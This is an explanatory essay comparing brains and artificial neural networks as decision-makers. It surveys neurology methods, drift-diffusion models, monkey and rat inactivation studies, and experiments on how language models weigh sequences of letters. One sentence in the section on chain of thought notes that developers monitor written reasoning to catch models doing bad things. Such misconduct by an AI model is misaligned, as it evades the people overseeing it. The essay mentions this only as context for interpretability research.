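# Brains, neural networks and decisions: can the methods of neurology explain AI behaviour?

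## What is the claim, and what must be known to judge it?

Neurologists are doctors who treat diseases of the brain and nerves. Much of their skill lies in using how a patient speaks, moves and answers questions to work out which part of the nervous system has gone wrong. Artificial neural networks are computer programs that pass numbers through many simple, connected units. They underlie most modern artificial intelligence, including language models, which continue text one fragment at a time and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some researchers propose studying these networks somewhat as a neurologist studies a patient.

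The argument for doing so has two steps:

1. Brains and artificial neural networks both reach decisions from sequences of inputs.
2. The methods of clinical neurology, which help explain the behaviour of damaged brains, could therefore help explain the behaviour of AI systems.

"Decision" here means that a system produces one output where it could have produced others, whether or not it is aware of doing so. Versace states the first step in *Explainable AI*, an essay on his website, where he says that the firing of our neurons determines which coffee we choose in much the same way that an AI system determines whether a picture contains a cat.

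Julius Fridriksson, who studies language loss after stroke at the University of South Carolina, is a more prominent defender of the second step. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026), his team deliberately disrupted a language model and gave it the same clinical tests as stroke patients. He says in Infosalus' *Así estudian los científicos el lenguaje de la IA* that methods from clinical neurology apply to artificial intelligence. He has a commercial interest as chief executive of ALLT.AI, which holds a patent on the method, according to its press release, *ALLT.AI Publishes First-Ever Study Using Brain Lesion Data* (2026).

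Fridriksson, however, argues for the second step without relying on the first. According to Infosalus, he reasons that language models learn from human language and that aphasia, the loss or impairment of language after brain damage, is a disturbance of human language, so a disrupted model might fail as his patients do. *Model reduction as interpretability*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes another argument, that neuroscience and AI research both produce descriptions too complicated for a person to interpret, and that a technique for simplifying one kind of system might work on the other.

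So the second step doesn't depend on the first, and the first may give it little support. A vending machine also takes in a sequence of coins and acts once the total is enough, but we don't use neurology to explain its faults. How much the first step supports the second depends on how alike brains and networks are, including whether they give early and late evidence similar weight and whether their similar failures have similar causes. It also matters what "explain" means. Finding the part of a network that produces an error is useful, but someone who relies on the network would also like to know what it will do with an input that nobody has tried.

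### Why anyone wants this

Programmers wrote many early AI systems as explicit rules, so a patient person could trace how such a program reached its answer. Language models are trained instead. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how training starts with a network whose parameters, the numbers that describe the connections inside it, are random. The network predicts the next word in a snippet of text, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times. Engineers choose the data, the objective and the overall design, but they do not write the procedure that the finished model follows. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compares the work to growing tomatoes, because a gardener can water and weed without knowing how the plant works.

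Researchers with a copy of a model can read every parameter and, for any prompt, record every activation, the number that a unit outputs for a given input. Quanta Magazine likens this to having a perfect map of a person's brain along with an electrode on each neuron. Yet these numbers do not explain the model's behaviour, and they are a poor guide to how it will respond to a new prompt. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", a passage quoted by velocityeleven in *Tracing Thought in Language Models*. Fridriksson writes that this matters in practice because organisations use these systems where failure has consequences, and can seldom explain why a particular system fails as it does.

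Researchers disagree about how opaque AI models are. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the AI company Goodfire, blamed much of the opacity on bad tools and a failure of imagination, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. One of his examples is a unit in an image-recognition network that responds to a seemingly arbitrary pair of things, the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects pointed things, since it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a snail's shell. In 2023 he interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that understanding part of a neuron's behaviour does not guarantee a complete picture, because the same neuron may do something quite different in combination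 with others.

### Neurons and artificial units

A biological neuron is a living cell that receives chemical signals from other neurons, largely through branching arms called dendrites. Some of these signals push it towards firing, while others hold it back. When it fires, a burst of electricity runs down a long fibre, the axon, and triggers the release of chemicals that reach the next cells. The junctions between cells are called synapses. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* puts the human total at 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. The timing and frequency of the bursts also carry information. Maggots, for example, have a neuron that fires more the further the body stretches, so its firing rate indicates how far the body has stretched as well as whether it has stretched at all.

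An artificial unit is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes several numbers as inputs, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and a is the activation. Training changes the weights and the constant. A common choice for the function f leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a unit has inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and a constant of 1. The sum is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so the unit outputs 0. If the second input drops to 1, the sum and the output both rise to 1. The negative weight acts roughly like an inhibitory connection in a brain.

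The function f has to be nonlinear, meaning its graph is not a straight line. If f were linear, a second layer of units would compute weighted sums of weighted sums, which are themselves weighted sums, so a hundred layers could compute only what one layer can.

Artificial neurons resemble biological ones because the first were models of brain cells. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off, and showed how networks of these cells could calculate with true and false statements. A cell with two inputs computes "and" if it needs both to be active before it fires, and "or" if one is enough. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that use strengthens the pathways between neurons. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958, a machine that learned to predict on which side of a punched card the next hole would fall, applied a similar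 idea by adjusting its weights after mistakes. The method for training networks of many layers, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues set out in an influential 1986 paper, owed much less to biology. Renato Duarte, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, writes in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) that the resemblance between today's networks and the brain is mostly conceptual.

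### Inside a language model

Nearly all well-known language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words, each with an identifying number. In the Mayo Clinic Platform's example, the question "What color is the sky?", the model replaces these numbers with vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the tokens' meaning, and adds information about each token's position in the sentence. Without that information, the model could confuse different orderings of the same words.

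Every position in the text now has its own vector, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. A layer leaves the old vector in place and adds its own result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer in most designs works in two stages:

x′ = x + attention(x), then x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

The attention stage moves information between positions using several parallel attention heads, each with its own weights. At every position, a head computes three further vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. It then mixes the values in those proportions. For example, in the unfinished sentence "The nurse who treated the two boys", the next word should be "was" rather than "were" to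 agree with "nurse", but nothing in "boys" indicates that. At "boys", a head that gives "nurse" a proportion of 0.8 would copy mostly from "nurse", bringing the information that the subject is singular to the position where the model predicts the next word.

The feed-forward stage works on each position separately. It is a large bank of the artificial units described above. Researchers usually mean these units when they refer to a language model's neurons. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, each with 6,400 neurons and 25 attention heads. Cammarata drew his sample from the total of 307,200 neurons. Neurons and heads are the parts of a model that researchers most often try to describe individually, as in the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025).

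After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The program picks one token, often with some randomness, and adds it to the text. The whole procedure then repeats for the next token, many times a second, as Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* describes. A transformer can process all the tokens of a prompt at the same time, with their order represented only in the vectors, but it produces its answer one token at a time.

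Chain of thought is the text a language model writes as reasoning before its answer. The model can use this text because each new token becomes part of the next input. Developers read it to catch misconduct. Futurism repeats a remark by Bowen Baker, a researcher at OpenAI, who has called the practice "pretty wildly successful" at finding models doing bad things.

### Which science of the brain?

The second step of the argument concerns clinical neurology, which is narrower than the "neuroscience" people often mention when they compare AI with the brain. A clinical neurologist starts from one patient and tries to establish where the damage is and what caused it. Damage to brain tissue from a stroke is a lesion. The neurological examination, in which a doctor tests functions such as strength, reflexes, sensation and speech, helps to locate the lesion when combined with the patient's history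 (American Academy of Neurology, 2024). A man who wakes with a weak right arm and can hardly speak probably has a lesion on the left side of his brain. Jean-Martin Charcot lectured on this kind of inference in Paris in 1875, matching the signs he saw in living patients with lesions in the brain.

Neuropsychology studies some of the same patients for a different purpose. A neuropsychologist uses a patient's deficits, the abilities that are lost or weakened, to infer how the mind is organised. People with damage to Wernicke's area, usually in the left temporal lobe, may speak at a normal pace yet say "foot" for "shoe", which is close in meaning, or "peg" for "leg", which is close in sound. If some patients made almost only errors of meaning and others almost only errors of sound, a neuropsychologist would suspect that the mind handles meaning and sound separately. Fridriksson's main tool, lesion-symptom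 mapping, belongs largely to neuropsychology. It is a statistical method for inferring, from many patients, which damaged regions go with which deficits.

Neuroscience covers both of these interests and much more, from the chemistry of synapses to the behaviour of healthy volunteers in brain scanners, and most of it involves no patients. This difference affects what counts as evidence for the argument. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a standard technique of AI research as essentially equivalent to an established method for analysing brain scans. This supports a link with neuroscience, but only indirectly a link with the neurologist's examination. Contact with neuropsychology has been even rarer. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) describes neuropsychologists and the researchers who take language models apart as two communities that have so far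 worked largely independently.

### Damage, examination, recording, stimulation

The methods of neurology fall into four families, and a study of Wernicke's area in the journal *Science* used three of them. Alexander Silva and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco wanted to know whether the area helps to produce speech as well as to understand it. According to Live Science's *New study rewrites the role of a major speech hub*, they first recorded from 28 people with epilepsy who already had electrodes on the surface of the brain, and found cells that fired about a quarter of a second before a spoken word. The recordings alone could not prove that the cells caused the speech, so the team also studied the effects of damage to the area. Among hundreds of people who had tumours removed from the temporal lobe, those whose surgery had harmed Wernicke's area were much more likely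 to have trouble speaking afterwards. In 13 people whose Wernicke's area was intact, the researchers also stimulated the brain through the electrodes and observed the effects.

Ablation, the counterpart of damage in an artificial network, is switching off or corrupting part of the network to see what changes. A researcher can do this permanently, by editing the parameters, or for a single prompt, by overwriting activations while the model runs. Fridriksson's disrupted language model is an example of ablation.

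Examination does not require access to the inside of the system. The examiner sets tasks of known difficulty, varies them one feature at a time, and notes what kinds of mistakes the system makes as well as how many. With a language model, the tasks are usually written prompts, and the examiner can also read the chain of thought.

Recording from a neural network is easy because every activation is available, but interpreting the activations is harder. Researchers usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from the activations. Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, describes picking one layer and training the classifier to find patterns that reliably appear in response to a particular concept. For example, a researcher might feed a model a thousand true and a thousand false sentences, record one layer's activations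 for each, train a probe to tell true from false, and test it on sentences it wasn't trained on.

Steering, the counterpart of stimulation, means adding a chosen direction to a network's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour. A direction is a list of numbers, one for each activation it alters. In a well-known demonstration, Anthropic's researchers amplified a pattern inside Claude that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally says that it is an AI model and has none. Data Science Central recounts that with the pattern amplified, Claude said it was the bridge, and brought up the bridge in reply to almost any question.

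## How does a brain turn a sequence of inputs into a decision?

For simple decisions, most neuroscientists start from evidence accumulation, the idea that a brain adds up noisy evidence over time until it has enough to make a choice. Gold and Shadlen (2007), in *The Neural Basis of Decision Making*, compare the process to a jury that hears the evidence piece by piece before reaching a verdict. In their terms, the decision variable is the running total, and the decision rule is the condition for stopping. The decision variable lasts from the first piece of evidence to the final choice, while a piece of evidence can last only an instant, so researchers can use this difference to tell the two apart in brain recordings.

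### The sequential probability ratio test

The mathematics comes from statistics. Suppose that a box contains either 60% red balls and 40% blue ones, or the reverse, and that both are equally likely. Someone draws one ball at a time, puts it back, and may stop to name the box whenever they like. A red ball is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely to come from the mostly red box as from the mostly blue one. Two red balls are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as likely. Multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, so the test keeps a running sum, the log-likelihood ratio:

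L = Σ ln [P(ball | mostly red box) / P(ball | mostly blue box)]

Each red ball adds ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 to L and each blue ball subtracts 0.405. After seven red balls and three blue ones, in any order, L is 4 × 0.405 = 1.62, so the odds are about 5 to 1 that the box is mostly red.

The sequential probability ratio test adds a rule for stopping. To keep errors below 5%, the person stops when the odds for either box reach 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. The logarithm of 19 is 2.944, and 2.944/0.405 = 7.3. A lead has to be a whole number, so one colour needs a lead of 8. The odds are then 1.5⁸, or 25.6 to 1, and the person is wrong about 3.8% of the time.

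It takes 37 draws on average to get there. The lead of the correct colour grows by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per draw. It ends at +8 in 96.2% of cases and at −8 in the rest, which averages 7.4, and 7.4/0.2 = 37. The same calculation for easier and harder boxes gives:

| Balls of the majority colour | Change in L per ball | Lead needed | Errors | Mean number of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.201 | 15 | 4.7% | 136 |
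| 60% | 0.405 | 8 | 3.8% | 37 |
| 70% | 0.847 | 4 | 3.3% | 9 |

Decision time rises steeply as the evidence gets weaker. The flexible stopping point saves a lot of time, because someone who had to fix the number of draws in advance would need about 75 to get errors down to 3.8% with the 60% box. Gold and Shadlen note that no other test reaches a given error rate with fewer observations on average. Alan Turing's team used the procedure in breaking the German Enigma cipher, where a correct answer was of little use if it came too late.

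### The drift-diffusion model

Evidence from the eyes and ears doesn't arrive in equal, countable steps. The drift-diffusion model therefore replaces the balls with a continuous stream. In each short time dt, the decision variable x changes by

dx = v dt + s dW

where dW is random noise with an average of zero. The model has four main parts:

- The drift, v, is the average rate at which evidence builds up for the correct choice. Clearer evidence means a higher drift.
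- The noise, s, sets how much x jitters around that average.
- The bounds, at +A and −A, are the levels at which the process stops and the choice is made.
- The starting point is the value of x before any evidence arrives.

An error happens when noise carries x to the wrong bound. If x starts halfway between the bounds, the model predicts both how often this happens and how long a decision takes:

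error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2Av/s²))

mean decision time = (A/v) × tanh(Av/s²)

For the 60% box, the drift is 0.2 per draw, the noise variance s² is 0.96 and the bounds are at 8. The formulas then give an error rate of 3.4% and a mean of 37 draws, close to the exact answer.

Moving the bounds closer together trades accuracy for speed. With the same box, reducing the required lead from 8 to 4 cuts the average from 37 draws to 13 but raises the error rate from 3.8% to 16.5%. Moving the starting point represents an expectation. Someone who knows beforehand that there is an 80% chance the box is mostly red can start L at ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386, as though red already had a lead of about 3.4. They will reach the red bound sooner, but will also reach it wrongly more often.

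Reaction times also include the time needed to see the stimulus and to move, so modellers add a constant for those. The predicted times have a long tail of slow responses, as do measured ones, because x sometimes wanders before it reaches a bound. But the simplest form of the model predicts that errors take as long as correct choices, and in real data they are often slower or faster. Modellers deal with this by letting the drift or the starting point vary from trial to trial, which improves the fit but also makes the model harder to refute.

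### Counting clicks

Simpler strategies can produce choices similar to those of an animal that adds up evidence, so a good fit to choices doesn't prove that the animal is adding it up. For example, a rat could go to whichever side first produces a quick burst of sound. Brunton, Botvinick and Brody (2013), in *Rats and Humans Can Optimally Accumulate Evidence for Decision-Making*, designed a task to tell such strategies apart. Nineteen rats and three people heard two streams of randomly timed clicks, one on the left and one on the right, and had to report which side had played more. Four people did a visual version with flashes. The researchers knew the time of every click, so they could test which version of an accumulation model best predicted individual choices.

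Their model allowed for a leaky memory, in which early clicks fade, and for the opposite, in which early clicks count for more than late ones. Neither fitted well, because the animals and people gave similar weight to evidence from the whole trial. A separate analysis that didn't rely on the model gave the same result. It estimated the integration kernel, which is how much the evidence at each position in a sequence influences the final choice. *Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) adapted the task for language models, using letters in place of clicks.

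Brunton and colleagues also asked where mistakes come from. Noise in hearing the clicks should grow with the number of clicks, while noise in remembering the total should grow with the length of the trial. The best estimate of the memory noise was zero in 13 of the 19 rats and in all the human participants. The noise in the rats' handling of each click had a variance of 1.9. If we ignore other effects, a trial with 20 clicks would therefore leave a typical error of about six clicks, which is more than enough to hide the difference between 11 clicks and 9. The rats also partly missed clicks that came right after another click, so they did not weight every click evenly, even though they weighted periods of time evenly.

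Weighting all clicks equally is the best policy in this task only because the correct answer stays the same throughout a trial. When the better side can change without warning, old clicks can mislead. *Rats adopt the optimal timescale for evidence integration in a dynamic environment* (2018) reports that rats in such a task discounted older clicks. They did so at close to the ideal rate, once the researchers allowed for noise in the rats' hearing.

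But we can learn little from the click task about how a decision ends. The experimenters chose when the sound stopped, and in most subjects the best-fitting bound was so high that it had hardly any effect.

### Activity that looks like the model

When a monkey can decide when to answer, researchers can measure both its choice and its reaction time. In one such task, the monkey watches a cloud of dots in which some move together and the rest flicker at random, then looks at one of two targets to report the shared direction. Experimenters make the task harder by reducing the share of dots that move together. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) fits the choices and reaction times of two monkeys over 19,749 trials with a model in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a bound.

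Much of the neural evidence comes from the lateral intraparietal area, or LIP, a part of the parietal cortex that helps plan eye movements. Each LIP neuron responds to a particular region of space. In the classic experiments, summarised in *Sequential sensory and decision processing in posterior parietal cortex*, researchers placed one of the targets in that region. When the monkey was going to choose that target, the neuron's average firing rate climbed until it reached a threshold, and then the eyes moved. This closely resembles a decision variable rising to a bound, but the same paper argues that much of the climb probably comes from preparing the eye movement, which LIP neurons are known to reflect.

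### Does the activity cause the choice?

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from LIP and the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion, and then silenced each area. Two monkeys judged the direction of a pattern that moved in seven pulses over about a second. Firing in MT rose quickly and then held steady, as expected of a motion sensor, whereas firing in LIP ramped up more steeply when the motion was stronger.

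Firing in LIP also predicted the monkeys' choices better than firing in MT. The researchers compared trials in which the motion was identical but a monkey chose differently. They measured how well a neuron's firing distinguished the two choices, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT. Anyone with only the recordings would have picked LIP as the place where the decision happens.

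The team then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily stops neurons from firing, and checked with electrodes that it had worked. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. Silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7% over 21 sessions, a change that chance could easily explain, and didn't make the monkeys rely more on early or late pulses. But in another task, when the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the side opposite the silenced tissue less often. Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, describe a similar pattern in rats, where silencing parietal cortex had a minor effect on choices in the click task and a strong one on free choices.

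So activity can track a decision closely without being necessary for it. LIP might receive a copy of a decision that other areas have made, or it might be one of several areas that do the same job.

*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales* (Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues, 2022) gives reasons to prefer the second explanation. The researchers silenced about one and a half times as much of LIP, in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys, and looked separately at the first hundred trials. All four monkeys now chose the target on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere less often. In sessions with a clear effect, they were right on only about 60% of the trials where that target was correct, compared with 80–100% for the other target. The bias then faded over a few hundred trials, although the neurons were still silent, and in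 three of the monkeys it was weaker in later sessions. Both changes suggest that other tissue had taken over.

Katz and colleagues had looked for this kind of compensation and found no sign of it. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier injections missed many of the relevant neurons, and that the more conspicuous motion gave the monkeys less reason to add up evidence over time. But in their own experiment, silencing LIP mainly pushed choices to one side, as moving the starting point would, and had no consistent effect on how well the monkeys used the evidence. They reply that a bias is to be expected, because the intact LIP in the other hemisphere represents the evidence for both options. On this evidence, LIP contributes to the decision, but nobody has shown that it adds up the evidence.

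Silencing the parietal cortex in rats had little effect on choices guided by clicks. *Causal contribution and dynamical encoding in the striatum during evidence accumulation* (2018) reports that rats do need part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, to perform the same task without impairment.

### Decision signals across the brain

If other areas can stand in for LIP, they should carry similar signals. The International Brain Laboratory, a research collaboration, looked for these signals in 139 mice that did the same task in 12 laboratories. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. For blocks of trials, the patch was on one side 80% of the time. The mice learned to use this, and when the patch was invisible they still picked the correct side on 58.7% of trials. This was better than chance, though a mouse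 that always knew the current block could have reached 80%.

*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 699 probes in 279 brain areas. The probes picked up 621,733 units, some of them mixtures of several cells, and 75,708 passed the tests for a well-isolated neuron. In the tenth of a second before the mouse turned the wheel, the firing of about 4% of neurons depended on the direction of the turn, after allowing for the stimulus and the block. Just after the stimulus appeared, the firing of only 0.5% depended on which side it was on.

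Neurons related to choice were spread over the cortex, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. Some of the strongest signals were in the midbrain and hindbrain, far from the parietal areas that had received so much attention. Signals about the stimulus appeared first in the visual system, after 34 to 78 milliseconds. They reached parts of the midbrain and hindbrain after about 100 to 120 milliseconds, and activity there ramped up.

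Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of systems produces the behaviour. Given the LIP experiments, that conclusion seems too strong, because all of this evidence is correlational. Activity just before a movement may reflect preparation for the movement as well as the decision. The same problem affects the readiness potential, a slow electrical change that precedes voluntary movements. Meshulam and colleagues themselves say they can't tell whether the different systems make specific contributions. Their map shows where information about a choice is available, but researchers would have to silence those areas to find out which ones the mouse needs.

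### What the model leaves out

All of these experiments use choices with a correct answer and a reward for finding it. Many decisions aren't like that. Someone choosing between an apple and a piece of chocolate may have all the relevant facts and still need to work out which they want. Neuroeconomists study choices of this kind, and Rangel, Camerer and Montague (2008) propose a separate framework for them in *A framework for studying the neurobiology of value-based decision making*.

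Accumulation models can take the values of different outcomes into account if someone supplies those values. Gold and Shadlen give a formula for a decision from a single piece of evidence. Suppose a doctor initially thinks a tumour is as likely as not. Each correct answer is worth 1, a false alarm is worth −1 and a missed tumour is worth −9. The doctor should then act as if there is a tumour whenever the likelihood ratio in its favour is above (1 + 1)/(1 + 9) = 0.2, even if the evidence is almost five to one against it. The formula doesn't explain why the doctor cares so much about missed tumours.

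Goals raise the same difficulty. An animal that answers too fast to be accurate may be doing badly or saving effort, and Gold and Shadlen point out that we can call a decision optimal only in relation to a goal. Emotion might also affect decisions in several ways. For instance, fear might lower the bound or shift the starting point. Fitting a model could reveal such a change without showing that fear caused it.

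An animal can act out of habit, without using the current evidence. A rat that has pressed a lever for food thousands of times may keep pressing when it is no longer hungry. Even in the click task, earlier trials influence the present one. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses in decision-making* analyses the choices of 152 rats, averaging more than 37,000 trials each, and argues that some mistakes that look like lapses of attention could come from biases left by previous trials.

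## Do language models weigh a sequence of inputs as brains do?

The claim that brains and language models both reach decisions from sequences of inputs has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that the output depends on the inputs so far, which is also true of a vending machine. The strong version is that brains and language models build up a decision variable in similar ways. If a language model kept a running total, as rats seem to in the click task, researchers could look for the total, measure whether it leaks, and predict the resulting mistakes.

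### Two ways of using the past

A system that keeps a running total updates its state one step at a time:

h(t) = f(h(t − 1), x(t))

Here x(t) is the input at step t and h(t) is the state afterwards. Whatever the system retains about earlier inputs has to be in h(t − 1). For someone drawing red and blue balls from a box, h could be the number of red balls drawn so far minus the number of blue, and f would add one for each red ball and subtract one for each blue. The drift-diffusion model has this form, and so do recurrent neural networks, which feed their own activations back in at the next step.

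A transformer doesn't need to compress earlier inputs into one state or keep a running total, because its attention heads can read every earlier token. Suppose a prompt contains 22 A's and 18 B's. A head could compare the counts in one step by giving each of the 40 letters an attention weight of 1/40 and copying a value of +1 from each A and −1 from each B. The result is (22 − 18)/40 = 0.1, which is positive because A is the more common letter.

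A transformer also takes in its own output. If it writes "A is ahead by 3", those words become part of the input for the next token and can serve the same purpose as h(t − 1). So a transformer that writes out its reasoning can work much like a step-by-step system, except that it keeps its state in the text.

Without written reasoning, a transformer has no obvious counterpart to decision time. It runs through the same number of layers for easy and hard questions, and nothing like a bound lets it stop early. Its answer does take shape gradually across the layers. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 28 open models and converted the vector at each layer into scores for the possible answers, as though that layer were the last. In most models, confident answers appeared around the layer where the activations took the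 most dimensions to describe. But the whole question is available from the first layer, unlike the clicks a rat hears one after another.

The difference in design may affect behaviour. In *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, 20 people sorted 96 pictures into animate and inanimate things. The reaction times of recurrent networks predicted the people's reaction times better than those of feedforward networks did, even though the researchers let the feedforward networks answer from intermediate layers. In a feedforward network, activity passes through the layers only once.

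### Counting letters

Xue and colleagues tested the strong version with their letter task. They gave the model two target letters, such as E and H, and told it that it was taking part in a psychophysics experiment. The model then received 40 letters, one per turn of the conversation, and had to identify which target appeared more often. In the standard condition, every letter was a target and the split was 22 to 18. The best rule is to add 1 for each E, subtract 1 for each H and choose the answer from the sign of the total. This rule weights every letter equally, whatever its position, so the ideal integration kernel is flat.

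The researchers tested seven models, each using at most 12 billion parameters per token. They filled in the reply "wait" after every letter but the last, so each model received the whole sequence. From that point they ran each trial twice, once with a direct answer and once with a chain of thought first. The two runs shared the same history, so any difference between them arose after the last letter, although the randomness settings also differed for some models.

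To estimate the kernel, the researchers fitted a regression:

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀ + error

Each x is +1 if the letter at that position is one target, −1 if it is the other, and 0 if it is neither. The number y is the difference between the model's final scores for the two answers, and b is a constant preference for one of them. Each weight w estimates how much a target letter at that position shifts the final preference. Ridge regression finds the weights that best predict y over about 200 trials, with a penalty on large weights to avoid fitting noise. If the last weight were 1 and the weights in the middle were 0.1, one H at the end would cancel ten E's in the middle.

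A language model is a convenient subject for this analysis because the researchers can measure how strongly it favours one answer. A rat only goes left or right, which reveals little about how close the decision was, so the researchers learn more from each trial with a model.

The models' direct answers were poor. Xue and colleagues scored them by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, which is 0 for complete certainty and 0.693 for an even guess. The average score was near 0.693, and worse than that in all but the two conditions with the most lopsided sequences. The models may still have been right more than half the time, because confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A model that gives 90% to one of the two answers in every trial, and is right in 60% of trials, would score 0.98.

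The kernels of the direct answers had a small peak at the start, little weight through most of the sequence and a steep rise at the end, so the last few letters largely determined the answer. The kernels in the click task, by contrast, were roughly flat.

The effect of length is also hard to explain if the models keep a running total. The researchers kept the proportions fixed, so the lead grew with length, from 2 letters in 20 to 4 in 40 and 6 in 60. If a counter made an independent error on each letter, going from 20 letters to 60 would triple the lead but increase the typical total error only by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. The counter should therefore do better on the longer sequence, but the models did worse.

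However, an uneven kernel isn't enough to identify its cause. A kernel that favours late letters could come from a running total that leaks, from one that doesn't leak but gives later letters more weight as they arrive, or from a system with no running total at all. Xue and colleagues therefore use the kernel to describe how the input affects the answer and don't infer a leak from it.

### What written reasoning adds

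When the models reasoned in writing first, they did better at every length and every level of difficulty, and their kernels became nearly flat. More even attention to the letters at the moment of the answer does not seem to explain the flatter kernels. In the four models whose attention the researchers could record, attention at that moment was concentrated on the first and last of the original letters, with or without written reasoning.

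In the reasoning trials that Xue and colleagues examined, the models went back through the letters, wrote down intermediate counts and sometimes checked them. When the models gave their final answer, part of their attention went to those written counts. The researchers conclude that written reasoning probably builds a total that the direct answers lack.

This seems the most likely reading, but Xue and colleagues didn't use probes to look for a running total in the activations at each turn. The models might have kept a total without using it in their direct answers. Language models can learn to count internally, since earlier work they cite found that a commercial model kept a running count of characters and used it to predict line breaks. Attention is also weak evidence about causes, and whether written reasoning produces the answers that follow it is a separate problem.

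The amount of reasoning depended much more on the number of letters than on how close the contest was, whereas in the drift-diffusion model close contests take much longer. But that model describes someone who may stop as soon as the evidence is good enough, while the language models had received all the letters and had to give an exact answer. Someone counting 40 letters exactly can't be sure which is more common until one has appeared more than 20 times, and with a split of 22 to 18 that takes about 37 letters on average. A person counting the letters in a written list would also take time in proportion to its length. So the models' reasoning looks like exact counting, a sensible way to do this task, rather than evidence accumulation to a bound.

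Practice didn't improve the direct answers. In a second experiment, the models played ten games of 20 letters in one conversation, without written reasoning, and were told after each game whether they had been right. They became more confident, assigned a lower probability to the correct answer, and relied even more on the last letter.

Xue and colleagues contrast this with people and animals, who make routine computations automatic. The contrast is a little unfair, because laboratory rats often practise for tens of thousands of trials, which changes their brains, while ten games in a conversation change only the model's input and not its parameters. The growing conversation may itself have done harm, as the share of attention that went to the current game's letters fell from 4.5% to 3.8%. A fairer comparison would require training a model on the task and then measuring its kernel again.

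Xue and colleagues also did not give the letter task to people, so there is no human benchmark. A person who saw 40 letters go by without time to count them might favour the recent ones too.

### Choosing which evidence to see

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, tested people on a task in which the player chooses which of four buttons to press. Each button shows red or green when pressed. One shows red 90% of the time, and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons blocked in any round, and then identifies the 90% button. Only this final answer counts towards success.

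The evidence adds up as it does with the coloured balls. A red from a button is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely if that button is the odd one, and a green is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as likely. Each button starts with a probability of 25%. One red raises it to 1.8/(1.8 + 3) = 37.5%, and a second raises it to 52%. A green on the first press lowers it to 6%. In natural logarithms, a red adds 0.59 and a green subtracts 1.61, so one green cancels nearly three reds. The best strategy is to press the most probable available button each time and name the most probable one at the end. This identifies the odd button in 67.8% of games, compared with 25% for guessing.

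Guiomar and colleagues recruited 50 people, of whom 46 finished all 100 games. They succeeded about 61% of the time, and the best language models did about as well. But the researchers also split each player's shortfall into two parts:

- The sampling loss is the success that a player gives up by pressing the wrong buttons. The researchers work out how well an ideal reasoner would have done with that player's evidence, and compare it with the best strategy.
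- The inference loss is the further success that a player gives up by drawing the wrong conclusion from that evidence.

| | Sampling loss | Inference loss |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

People chose their evidence almost perfectly but made mistakes in using it, while the models did the reverse. People and the best models had similar success rates, so comparing only those rates would have hidden this difference.

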